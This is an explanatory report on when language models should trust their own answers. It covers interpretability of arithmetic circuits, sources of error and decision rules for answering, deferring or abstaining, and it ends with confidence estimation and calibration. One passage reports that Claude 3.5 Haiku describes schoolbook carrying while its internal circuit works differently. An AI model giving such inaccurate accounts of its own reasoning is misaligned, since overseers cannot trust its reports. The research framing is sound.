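# Teaching language models when not to trust their own answers

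## How does a language model work out an answer without tools, and where does it fail?

A language model is a program that has learned to predict how a piece of writing continues by training on a very large amount of text. Assistants such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini run on language models trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Most can also use tools. The model writes a request to a calculator, a search engine or a program that runs code, and the surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input as text.

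Suppose a model with a calculator gets three problems: 2 + 2, 347 × 28, and the product of two twelve-digit numbers. It should answer the first directly, since the calculator can only add delay. It should use the calculator for the third, because the answer has 23 or 24 digits and a single wrong digit makes it wrong. The choice is less clear for 347 × 28. Many current models get a problem of that size right most of the time without writing out the steps, and writing them out usually helps. The calculator always gets it right, provided the model enters the right numbers. So the best choice depends on how often the model gets similar problems wrong and how much a wrong answer would matter.

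A language model without tools can reach an answer in three ways. In a single-pass answer, it responds immediately, without writing out any working. The model splits the question into tokens (words, pieces of words, or short runs of digits), sends them through a fixed stack of layers, and produces the next token. A long number takes several passes, one per token, but in each pass the model has only those layers to do the arithmetic.

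With written reasoning, the model first writes that 8 × 347 is 2,776 and 20 × 347 is 6,940, then adds them. Each line becomes part of the text the model reads as it continues, so no single pass has to do the whole calculation. The model still has to add 2,776 and 6,940 correctly by itself. Both methods produce an internal answer, this report's term for an answer the model reaches without outside help.

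The third route is a hand-off, in which the model passes the question, or one step of it, to a tool, a person, another model or a checker. A calculator is an exact tool, which means it gives the correct result as long as the calculation is entered correctly.

Choosing well among these routes takes two abilities that psychologists who study how people think about their own thinking call monitoring and control. Monitoring is judging how reliable one's answer is, and control is acting on that judgement. A model could correctly judge that it has almost no chance with the twelve-digit product and write down 24 digits anyway, which would be a failure of control. Another model might use the calculator whenever its internal estimate of success was low, but have estimates that bore no relation to its real success rate. That would be a failure of monitoring, even though its control worked. The two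 failures can look identical from outside, because in both cases the model gives a wrong number when it should have called a tool.

### How a model adds in its head

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed look inside a commercial model. It traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from October 2024, answers 36 + 59 in a single pass. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, works out the circuit. Individual neurons are hard to read because one neuron usually takes part in many unrelated computations, so the researchers built a more readable stand-in for parts of the network out of 30 million "features". Many of these switch on for something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9. The researchers then followed which features switched on which others.

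The model adds 36 and 59 using two parallel processes. One estimates the rough size of the sum: features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 together activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds only the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature that acts like an entry in a memorised addition table, which in turn activates "the sum ends in 5". Both results influence the output, and the model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

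A diagram like this is only a hypothesis about the real model, so the researchers tested it. They had found the 6-and-9 feature active in text that hardly looks like addition, including a journal citation where the model had to predict the year from the volume number. When they swapped that feature for the 9-and-9 feature, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which is fairly strong evidence that the 6-and-9 feature does the adding.

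Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It described the schoolbook method of adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But it had produced 95 with the same circuit as before, in which one path estimates the sum's rough size and another works out its last digit. The researchers attribute the mismatch to two different kinds of learning. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to do sums through whatever internal changes improved its predictions, and nothing forced the two to agree. For anyone deciding whether to trust an answer, a model's tidy explanation is therefore weak evidence of how it reached that answer.

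Earlier work on smaller, open models had suggested this. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four models, chiefly Llama3-8B, and found that they do arithmetic by combining many simple rules of thumb, a "bag of heuristics", rather than by following a general procedure or recalling memorised answers. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron fires for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and their combined effect gives 158 the highest score. About 200 neurons per layer, some 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the arithmetic, and the researchers could match 91% of the most important neurons to a recognisable rule of thumb.

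Training on written procedures does not necessarily remove such shortcuts. Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, trained a very small model from scratch on worked arithmetic, using an Indonesian method for teaching arithmetic to people. The method works from left to right, the same order in which a model writes. The model first learned the written procedure. Later in training, it also developed a kind of mental arithmetic, retrieving intermediate results without working through the steps.

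Nikankin and colleagues studied only problems that the models answered correctly, with numbers up to about 1,000, so their findings explain success on small sums better than failure on large ones. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published cases are the successes. Newer models may also be built differently. The newsletter Latent.Space (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, described that OpenAI model as "lightly looped", a term for networks that pass data through some of the same layers more than once. A looped model can do more computation before it writes anything, and it may well do arithmetic differently.

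### A default "I don't know"

A model can use a method to do arithmetic, but it either knows a plain fact or doesn't. Lindsey and colleagues found something close to a built-in monitor of whether it does in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they had the model continue a text about the sport played by Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it wrote "pickleball", a sensible guess for a text predictor because the name of some sport probably comes next. When they asked the same model the question as an assistant, it apologised and said it had no reliable record of such a person.

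They attribute the difference to a group of "can't answer" features that the question-and-answer format switches on by default. Unfamiliar names strengthen these features. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and allow the model to answer "basketball".

When the researchers turned up the known-entity features for Michael Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, such as chess. When they turned those features down for Michael Jordan, it sometimes used words suggesting uncertainty.

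The circuit can also misfire without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, it declined to answer. The known-entity features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model also declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

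The trouble is that the signal responds to whether the name is familiar, while the question turns on whether the model knows the person's papers. Usually the two go together. Where they come apart, the model makes something up about exactly the people it has read most about. In the terms above, control did its job in the Karpathy case, since the refusal was off when the signal said it should be off. Monitoring failed, because the signal measured the wrong thing. (Whether the confidence that models state in words has the same flaw is a question for a later section.)

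This is also only part of the mechanism. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity to have interesting effects, and switching on the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Recognition probably can't help much with arithmetic either, since every digit in a twelve-digit multiplication is familiar.

### Why the errors come without warning

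*AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports tests of leading 2025 models on addition, the easiest of the operations that cause trouble. All the models got worse as the numbers grew longer, although not always steadily. Most of the mistakes were of two kinds. In a misalignment error, the model shifts one number sideways, so it adds the wrong digits together. In a close-carry error, the model carries a 1 when the digits in a column add up to 9, or fails to carry when they add up to 10. These two kinds made up 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

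The close-carry errors follow a simple formula fairly well. If a model gets each borderline column wrong with probability p, independently of the others, then it gets a sum with n such columns right with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

When the digits are random, about one column in five is borderline. Suppose, purely for illustration, that p, the chance of the model getting a borderline column wrong, is 1%. A fifty-digit sum has around ten borderline columns, and the model gets it right about 90% of the time. A 500-digit sum has around a hundred, and the model gets it right about 37% of the time. The model is no worse at any one column of the longer sum, and the columns don't get harder partway through, so the first mistake can come anywhere.

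Small errors also compound when a model writes out its reasoning. Long multiplication of two twelve-digit numbers takes 144 single-digit products, and then twelve rows have to be added. If a model got one in a thousand of those products wrong, again only as an illustration, it would get all 144 right about 87% of the time, before counting any mistakes in the addition.

*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) gives an example of such a slip on a far smaller problem. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to work out 62 × 79 by long multiplication. It laid out the problem correctly and got the right partial products, 558 for 9 × 62 and 4,340 for 70 × 62, but added them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898. It then put the wrong total under a heading for the final answer, just as it would have done with a correct one.

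How a problem looks only partly predicts whether a model will get it wrong. Longer problems are generally harder, but the pattern of digits also matters. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested three training stages of a model on specially built sets of problems. The model did best when a carry ran through every digit, with 96.8% to 100% correct, though a person working by hand would probably expect the opposite. The hardest problems were those whose digits suggested a long chain of carries that never formed, with 65.6% to 73.8% correct. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that a small change in the digits can flip an answer from right to wrong even when the model is run without randomness.

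The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites research in which models doing multiplication struggled most with the middle digits of the product. That is roughly what one would expect if they multiply the way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds, though nobody has shown that they do. For 347 × 28, one path would estimate a number near 9,800, and another would use 7 × 8 = 56 to get a last digit of 6. Neither path determines the middle digits of the correct answer, 9,716. A model that failed this way would give a number with the right length, beginning and ending, so the error would be very hard to notice.

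Another survey, *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), reports a sudden failure rather than a gradual decline, with models trained on additions of up to N digits failing catastrophically at N + 1. It attributes this to the way models encode each token's position, which generalizes poorly to distances not seen in training. The two patterns may occur in different models, since some are trained only on sums up to a set length, while commercial models have seen numbers of all lengths, though fewer long ones. A sudden failure would be easier to manage, because a fixed rule could send every sum above the limit to a calculator. If accuracy declines gradually, any such rule will allow some errors below its limit and cause some unnecessary calculator calls above it.

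### Where the limit lies now

What a model can do without tools changes with each generation. In October 2025, *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* reported that models answering with little or no reasoning were excellent at addition but very poor at multiplication, division and powers, where none scored above 60% on a scale based on the size of the error. Models that reasoned at length did much better, but used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on one calculation that could have been done with a single call to a calculator.

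By July 2026, models did better on short multiplications. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models solve more than 90% of three-digit multiplications with no written reasoning, but even the leading models can't do five-digit ones. The limit is therefore about four digits, and the paper tests models on four-digit problems, with instructions to give only the number. The two papers use different problems and scoring, so comparing their results doesn't show how much models improved. GPT-6 Astra came out after both, in September 2026, and newer models may be able to multiply longer numbers.

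Most models now usually solve the problem this section began with, 347 × 28. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, tests how reliable models are on easy problems. It contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the 18 models tested had to answer without outside tools.

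On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% right. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right every time, across repeated runs and across the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. Among 12 representative models, including cheaper and faster ones, the weakest scored 18.6% by this strict standard, but all 12 scored at least 98.5% when one success in several tries was enough. So the models could answer nearly every question correctly, but not on every attempt.

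Part of that drop comes from multiplication, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent tries all right only 89% of the time. The questions are also a biased sample of easy questions, because each family grew from one that at least one of five recent models had already got wrong. In addition, 73% of the wrong answers involved reading images, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text, and only 12 of the questions are plain arithmetic. The 86% therefore doesn't estimate how often a model fails at everyday sums. It does show that one correct answer proves little about how often the model would be right on repeated questions of the same kind, and a hand-off decision depends on that rate.

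## When is it better to hand a question over than to answer it?

How high that rate has to be before a model should answer for itself depends on the price of a mistake and on what help is available. Let a right answer be worth 1 point and let a wrong one cost L points. If the model is right with probability p (the next section covers ways of estimating p), its own answer is worth on average

p − (1 − p)L = p(1 + L) − L.

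A helper, such as a calculator or a person, is right with probability q and costs c points per question in money, delay or effort. If its mistakes do as much damage as the model's, handing the question over is worth

q(1 + L) − L − c.

The model should answer for itself when its own answer is worth at least as much as the hand-off. The −L on each side cancels, and dividing by 1 + L gives

p ≥ q − c/(1 + L).

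Abstaining, for example by saying "I don't know", scores 0. Answering is at least as good as that when p(1 + L) − L ≥ 0, which means

p ≥ L/(1 + L).

Now suppose that L = 4, so that one mistake cancels out four right answers.

| Alternative to answering | q | c | Average worth of the alternative | Answer if p is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.985 | 0.997 |
| Person | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
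| Abstaining | – | – | 0 | 0.80 |

If the model gets products like 347 × 28 right 90% of the time, its own answer is worth 0.9 × 5 − 4 = 0.5 points, which is less than the 0.985 for using a calculator but more than the 0.25 for asking a person. So whether 90% confidence is high enough depends on the help available, and the model should use a calculator if it has one but answer by itself if it can only ask a person.

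The penalty for a mistake (L) affects the threshold most when the fee for help is high. With no penalty (L = 0), the threshold for asking the person falls to 0.45. At L = 99 it is 0.945, almost the person's accuracy. The calculator's threshold stays close to 0.99 or above throughout because its fee is so small.

When the person is available, abstaining is never the best choice here, because it scores 0 and asking is worth more than that. This would change if the fee rose above 0.75. *CATWAY* (2026) proves a related result for robots that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. When the penalty for asking is small enough, the robot acts above one level of confidence, refuses below a lower one and asks in between, so it never has to weigh acting against refusing.

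### What a wrong estimate costs

The rule needs the true p, but a model has only an estimate. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a similar scoring rule and notes that it gives a model a reason to answer only above the threshold, but doesn't ensure that the model's estimate of p is accurate. A bad estimate does no harm if it falls on the same side of the threshold as the true p. If it falls on the other side, the model loses (1 + L) times the distance between the true p and the threshold.

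Suppose a model puts its chance of being right at 95% but is right 70% of the time. If it can ask the person, it still answers, because 95% is above the 0.85 threshold. It averages −0.5 points per question where asking would have averaged 0.25, so over 100 questions it scores 75 points less than it would have by asking. If its only alternative were to abstain, answering would lose it 50 points. With a calculator it would lose nothing, because 95% is below the 0.997 threshold and the model would hand the question over. Overconfidence loses points with a calculator only when the model puts its chance above 99.7%. For example, a model that puts its chance at 99.9% and is right 90% of the time skips the calculator and loses about 49 points per 100 questions.

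A good estimate of its chance of being right helps a model only if the model uses it to decide when to seek help. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 2,291 multiple-choice questions. Each prompt stated an expert's accuracy and the points deducted for consulting the expert. Wrong answers scored 0, so a model should have consulted the expert only when its own chance of being right was below the expert's accuracy minus the deduction. At the highest deduction for waiting, 1.5 points, even a correct answer from the expert left the model with −0.5 at best, which is worse than the 0 it would get for answering wrongly itself. All seven models still consulted the expert, on between 20.8% and 94.1% of the questions. In a wider test of 46 models, 16 did so more than half the time at that deduction.

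The models seem to struggle partly with the arithmetic. When You and colleagues gave the seven models p, q and the fee as plain numbers, the models picked the better action 58.5% to 69.0% of the time. Always choosing the same action would have scored 50%. When the prompt also gave the two expected scores, the models picked the better action 83.4% to 99.7% of the time. Their reasoning mode was switched off, though, and they might do the arithmetic better if they could write it out.

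### From Chow's rule to risk-coverage curves

The threshold for abstaining is much older than language models. C. K. Chow studied it for character recognition in 1957, and in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) he described the best rule for when to reject a case rather than label it. The rule assigns a penalty of 1 to an error and a smaller penalty d to a rejection. As *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it for any number of labels, the machine rejects a case when the most probable label has a probability of 1 − d or less.

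This is the same rule as p ≥ L/(1 + L), except at an exact tie. With L = 4, a mistake scores 5 points less than a right answer and abstaining scores 1 point less, so d, the ratio of the smaller loss to the larger, is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same numbers to point out that the machine doesn't need to know the exact probability, because once it is above 0.8, it makes no difference whether it is also above 0.88 or 0.96. But errors that move the estimate across the threshold do matter, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong.

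*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) applied a cautious version of the rule to a Llama model, using the lowest of several probability estimates. When the penalty for a mistake was half the reward for a right answer, the model answered 54% of the questions in a reading test, with 93% accuracy. When the penalty was four times the reward, it answered 16% of the questions, all correctly.

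Often nobody can say how large the penalty for a mistake should be, but somebody can say what error rate is tolerable. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, give the example of a 2% error limit and look for the system that answers as many cases as possible within it. They define coverage as the share of cases the system answers and risk as its average loss on those cases, which is the error rate when answers are simply right or wrong. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) contrasts this approach with Chow's, in which the penalties are set first and determine the error rate.

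El-Yaniv and Wiener also studied how a system could guarantee no errors. It would reject every case on which any two rules that fit the training data disagree. If there are finitely many possible rules and one of them is perfect, the share of rejected cases shrinks as the data grow. With infinitely many possible rules, even ones as simple as straight dividing lines, the system must reject everything in the worst case. A system may therefore have to give up much of its coverage to reach a very low error rate.

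The table below shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024, on a multiple-choice test of common sense. The coverage and error figures come from *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026), which measured uncertainty by how much ten sampled answers to a question differed in meaning. The third column applies a formula from *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025). If a model is right on a share *a* of all questions and ranks every right answer above every wrong one, it makes no errors until coverage reaches *a*, and beyond that its error rate is 1 − *a*/coverage. The last column gives each row's score with L = 4 and 0 for abstaining.

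| Coverage | Errors among answers given | Errors with perfect ranking | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 4.3% | 0% | 44.9 |
| 77% | 9.2% | 0% | 41.4 |
| 88% | 14.2% | 10.5% | 25.6 |
| 97% | 19.2% | 18.7% | 3.9 |
| 100% | 21.1% | 21.1% | −5.5 |

Raising coverage from 57% to 77% lowers the score, even though 91% of the answers at 77% coverage are right and the threshold is 80%. The threshold applies to each answer separately, and only about 76% of the extra answers are right. An operator who looks only at average accuracy will therefore let too many weak answers through.

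### Why a hand-off needs both calibration and discrimination

Suppose two models each answer 80 of the same 100 questions correctly, and both can ask the person from the first table, with the threshold at 0.85. Model A reports 80% confidence on every question, so its calibration is perfect but its discrimination is no better than chance. It hands over all 100 questions and scores 25 points.

Model B gives 99% confidence on the 80 questions it gets right and 95% on the 20 it gets wrong, so it has perfect discrimination but poor calibration. It answers every question and scores 80 − 20 × 4 = 0. If it also had good calibration, it would answer the 80, hand over the 20 and score 85.

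Model B is easy to repair, because anyone with a record of its past answers could see that the cut-off belongs at about 97%. No cut-off helps with model A, since all its answers look alike. Rabanser and Papernot prove that rescaling confidence without changing the order of the answers leaves accuracy unchanged at every level of coverage. In their tests on image classifiers, temperature scaling, the most common adjustment, greatly improved calibration but barely reduced the gap to perfect ranking. Averaging five separately trained networks did reduce the gap, because it changed the order.

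*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) reports a result close to model A. The researchers trained versions of Qwen3-4B to decide, before attempting a maths problem, whether to solve it or delegate it. One version chose to solve 82.4% of the problems and could solve 81.8%, counting a problem as solvable if at least one of five attempts succeeded. Although these totals nearly match, it made the right choice on only 79.0% of the problems, slightly fewer than if it had attempted them all.

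### When the helper makes mistakes too

Chow's rule gives every rejection the same penalty, which amounts to assuming that whoever takes over is equally good at every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped that assumption and called the result learning to defer. Their example is a model that screens for melanoma and is bad at recognising the non-pigmented kind. Under Chow's rule, the model would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should classify them itself, despite its low confidence. Madras and colleagues show that rejection with a fixed penalty is the special case in which the helper's expected loss is the same for every input.

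In the decision rule, q therefore depends on the question as well as the helper. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that when only errors matter, the best policy is to defer whenever the model's chance of being right on a case is no higher than the expert's. The rule can also include a fee for consulting the expert. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) sets the penalty for deferring at α for an expert error plus a fixed β. If the penalty for a model error is 1, setting α = 1 and β = c/(1 + L) gives the rule at the start of this section.

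Suppose the person who is right 95% of the time overall is right only 70% of the time on one subject. Handing the person a question on that subject then scores −1 point on average. A model with p = 0.75 averages −0.25 if it answers, so it should abstain if it can. Madras and colleagues point out that in practice somebody usually has to decide in the end. In that case the model should answer, because −0.25 is better than −1.

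A scoring scheme that ignores the helper's mistakes sets the threshold for answering too high. One of You and colleagues' variants deducts points for the model's own wrong answers but none for the helper's. The threshold then becomes (q − c + L)/(1 + L), which for this subject is 0.84 when it should be 0.60. A model following this scheme would hand most of its hard questions to a helper who knows less than it does.

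Mozannar and Sontag add that the model and the deferral rule should be trained together. In their example, a simple classifier faces two groups of cases, and the expert handles the larger group perfectly. A classifier trained alone on both groups fits neither, but one trained with the deferral rule can leave the larger group to the expert and learn the smaller one.

### Putting a guarantee on the error rate

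An operator may want a guarantee that, say, at most 10% of a system's answers will be wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to add such a guarantee to a trained neural network. The operator sets the error rate, and the system rejects enough cases to meet it with high probability.

Dong and Shinnou's version for language models begins with a set of questions whose answers are known. They run the model on all of them and record how uncertain it was about each and whether it was right. For each possible threshold, they count the n answers that pass and find the share r of those that are wrong. Since r could be low by luck, they add a safety margin. The simpler of their two formulas gives an upper limit of

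r + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the chance, which the operator chooses, that the promise fails. They then pick the most permissive threshold whose upper limit is within the target. (Trying many thresholds gives luck more chances, so the full method either tests them in a fixed order or uses a larger margin.)

With δ at 10%, if a threshold passes 200 answers and 5% of them are wrong, the upper limit on its error rate is 12.6%, which misses a 10% target. With 1,000 answers and the same share wrong, the upper limit is 8.4%, which meets the target. The first four rows of the risk-coverage table come from a tighter version of this method with targets of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, and the average error rate stayed just under each. The method can't always find a threshold that meets the target. For Vicuna-7B, an older model that was wrong on 41% of the questions, it found none for a 5% target in any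 of 100 attempts.

Certifying a strict error limit also takes a lot of data. The calculator's threshold of 0.997 allows an error rate of 0.3%. To certify even an average error rate that low with δ at 10%, the tighter formula requires 767 accepted answers in a row without a mistake.

The guarantee assumes that future questions come from the same source as the test questions. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) changed only the mix of question groups, and a standard threshold exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials. With separate thresholds by group and difficulty, two models had no violations in 500 trials on a science test, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. This remedy works only for groups that the designer thought of beforehand.

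Thresholds are less reliable on wholly new kinds of question. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) found that models were overconfident on questions from unfamiliar sources, so wrong answers passed the threshold. Training a separate confidence estimator on other unfamiliar sources helped. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *SHIFT-JEV*, with small recent models and a 10% limit. Thresholds on the model's highest option probability exceeded the limit in 5 to 15 of 27 tests, depending on the model, compared with 3 to 5 for thresholds on a learned risk score. They acknowledge that no method can give a guarantee for unseen changes.

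### The case for always using the tool

Because so much can go wrong with confidence estimates, there is a very strong case for skipping them when the tool is a calculator and calling it every time. Under the point values above, a needless call loses at most 0.015 points, the difference between a certain right answer and the calculator's 0.985. Skipping the calculator when p is 0.9 loses 0.485, about 32 times as much. Always calling it therefore scores within 0.015 points per question of perfect judgement about when to call.

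Deciding whether to hand a question over also takes computation. Dong and Shinnou's uncertainty measure requires ten sampled answers per question. Yang and colleagues' trained model writes about 151 tokens before it chooses between solving and delegating, which can be much longer than a calculator call.

Simple policies also have some experimental support. You et al. had eight models answer 2,000 trivia questions, with a larger model as the expert. When outside software applied the decision rule in place of the models' own choices, scores rose by 0.180 to 0.273 points per question. The software did at least as well with a single accuracy figure for each model as with the model's confidence on each question. But this supports fixed rules more than constant delegation, since the software still stopped sending questions to the expert when the fees got too high. The per-question confidence may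 also have been poor, as one model had the same confidence on every question.

The argument for handing a question over weakens as the penalty for asking grows. A model that is right 95% of the time earns 0.75 points per question by itself, and always asking the person would cut that to 0.25. Even requests with a small penalty add delay, and a later section covers the measured harm from needless ones.

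The calculator's 0.999 is also generous, because q has to cover the whole hand-off. If the model enters the right calculation 98% of the time, q falls to about 0.979 and the threshold to 0.977. The model can easily copy two numbers, but in a word problem it first has to work out which calculation to do. If it misreads the problem, it will get the wrong answer with or without the calculator.

Tools fail too, and it matters whether the model can detect the failure. Suppose a calculator is unavailable 5% of the time and returns an error message when it is. A model that is right 90% of the time on its own (p = 0.9) can then use its own answer, and the two together are still right 99.4% of the time. When a search engine returns a plausible but outdated page, the model gets no error message, so each such failure lowers the tool's accuracy, q.

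Finally, some questions have no tool that can answer them. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), annotators sort requests into four groups: those that call for a tool, those the model can answer directly, those that need more information from the user, and those the model cannot answer at all. They are told not to choose a request for more information just to be safe. Even a model that always searches has to decide whether to believe what it finds. If a search for Michael Batkin's sport turns up only other people with that name, q may be close to zero, and at L = 4 a call with a penalty of 0.01 beats abstaining only if q is above 0.802.

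## How is a model's confidence measured, and how accurate is it today?

Every threshold in the last section is compared with p, the chance that the model's own answer is right. Nobody can see p in a single answer, because an answer is simply right or wrong. Researchers can only estimate it, and they have five common ways of doing so. The product 347 × 28 = 9,716 can go through all five. (The probabilities for it below are invented, to show how each method works.)

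### Five estimates for one product

The estimate that needs the least computation uses probabilities the model already produces. Before writing each token, a model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose it answers in a single pass and writes 9,716 as two tokens, "971" and "6". If it gave the first a probability of 0.92 and the second, given the first, 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of 0.92 × 0.95, or about 0.87.

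Using the probabilities the model assigned to its answer adds no computation, but it only works if the developer gives access to them. These probabilities also depend on how the answer is worded. If the model was just as likely to write "The answer is 9,716" as the wording it chose, the probability is split between the two and each looks doubtful. Written reasoning can make a wrong answer look certain. In the first section's example, Qwen3-8B added two partial products wrongly and then copied the wrong total under its final heading. A model that copies a number from the line above will usually give its digits a probability near 1, even if the number is wrong.

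A second method has the model classify its own answer as true or false. A new prompt contains the question and the proposed answer, 9,716, and the confidence estimate is the probability the model assigns to the word "true", say 0.93. This requires one more short pass through the model, and the answer's wording has little effect on the estimate. But the same weights produce both the answer and the verdict, so if the model has learned something false, it will often classify the resulting wrong answer as true.

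The third method is to ask the model for a percentage. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) told models to give an explanation, then an exact answer, then a confidence score between 0% and 100%. A model asked to calculate 347 × 28, for example, might give its answer a score of 95%. This method takes a few extra tokens and works with any model, even one available to outsiders only through a chat window.

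The confidence a model reports depends a lot on how one asks for it. On GSM8k, a set of simple maths word problems, OpenAI's o3 got about 97% right but gave an average confidence of only 84%. When Han and colleagues also asked it to explain its confidence score, it never wrote the explanation, but its average confidence rose to 90% and its calibration error fell from 24% to 9%. Its accuracy barely changed. Two other OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini, tended to report 100% confidence on every problem.

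The fourth method is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and count how often the answers agree. If eight of ten answers are 9,716, the estimated confidence in that answer is 80%.

Counting is easy with numbers and harder with sentences, since "Warsaw" and "She was born in Warsaw" are the same answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, dealt with this by grouping answers that mean the same thing, using a second model to judge whether each implies the other. Semantic entropy then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. In a simple version, where each group has a share s of the samples, it is

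H = −Σ s ln s.

For the ten samples above, H is about 0.64. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and about 2.3 if all ten differed. H isn't a probability, so an operator who wants one has to check how often answers with similar entropy were right in the past. Sampling also takes more compute. Han and colleagues put it at 100 times as much on hard reasoning questions and called that prohibitive. Entropy also can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, because H is 0 whenever all ten answers agree, even if they are wrong.

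The last method is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. A researcher runs the model on thousands of questions with known answers, stores the activations h for each, and fits weights w and an offset b so that

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

comes out high when the model was right and low when it was wrong. If w·h + b is 2 for 347 × 28, the estimate is 0.88. A finished probe costs almost nothing to run, but building one takes labelled questions and access to the model's insides. A probe trained on trivia may also pick up signals that mean nothing in arithmetic.

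| Method | Estimate | Extra cost per question | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.87 | None | Mixes up wording and truth |
| "Is this answer true?" | 0.93 | One short pass | Approves its own false beliefs |
| Stated percentage | 0.95 | A few tokens | Changes with the prompt, often too high |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.80 | Nine more answers | Misses repeated mistakes |
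| Probe | 0.88 | Almost none | May not carry over to new subjects |

The choice of method can determine whether the model hands a question to a person. If the person from the last section is available and the threshold is 0.85, the model would answer for itself based on four of these estimates, but would ask the person based on the sampling estimate.

Confidence can also be measured before the model writes anything, either with a probe or by prompting the model for a percentage. This avoids generating an answer that would be thrown away. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The models' confidence tracked accuracy only on questions close to the training data (the next section covers what it tracked elsewhere).

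### Expected calibration error

To find out whether any of these numbers can be trusted, a researcher needs many answers. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

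where bin b holds n_b of the N answers. Here is a made-up model that has answered 100 questions.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 15 | 75% | 15 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 0 | 0.0 |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 | 7.5 |
| All | 100 | 79 | 79% | | ECE = 10.5 |

The model's average confidence is 83.5%, only 4.5 points above its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is larger than that gap because underconfidence in one bin doesn't cancel overconfidence in another.

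Some benchmarks use a root-mean-square version, which squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root. This gives large gaps more weight, and the result here is 12.5.

ECE doesn't measure how much harm the errors do. If this model can ask the person, the gap of 15 percentage points in the lowest bin does no harm, since 60% and 75% are both below the 0.85 threshold. The gap in the top bin is just as large but leads to a loss of 12.5 points, because the model answers those 50 questions itself and averages 0 points on them, when asking would have averaged 0.25. ECE also ignores discrimination, so a model that gave 79% every time, much like model A in the last section, would have an ECE of zero on these questions.

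### What the early results showed

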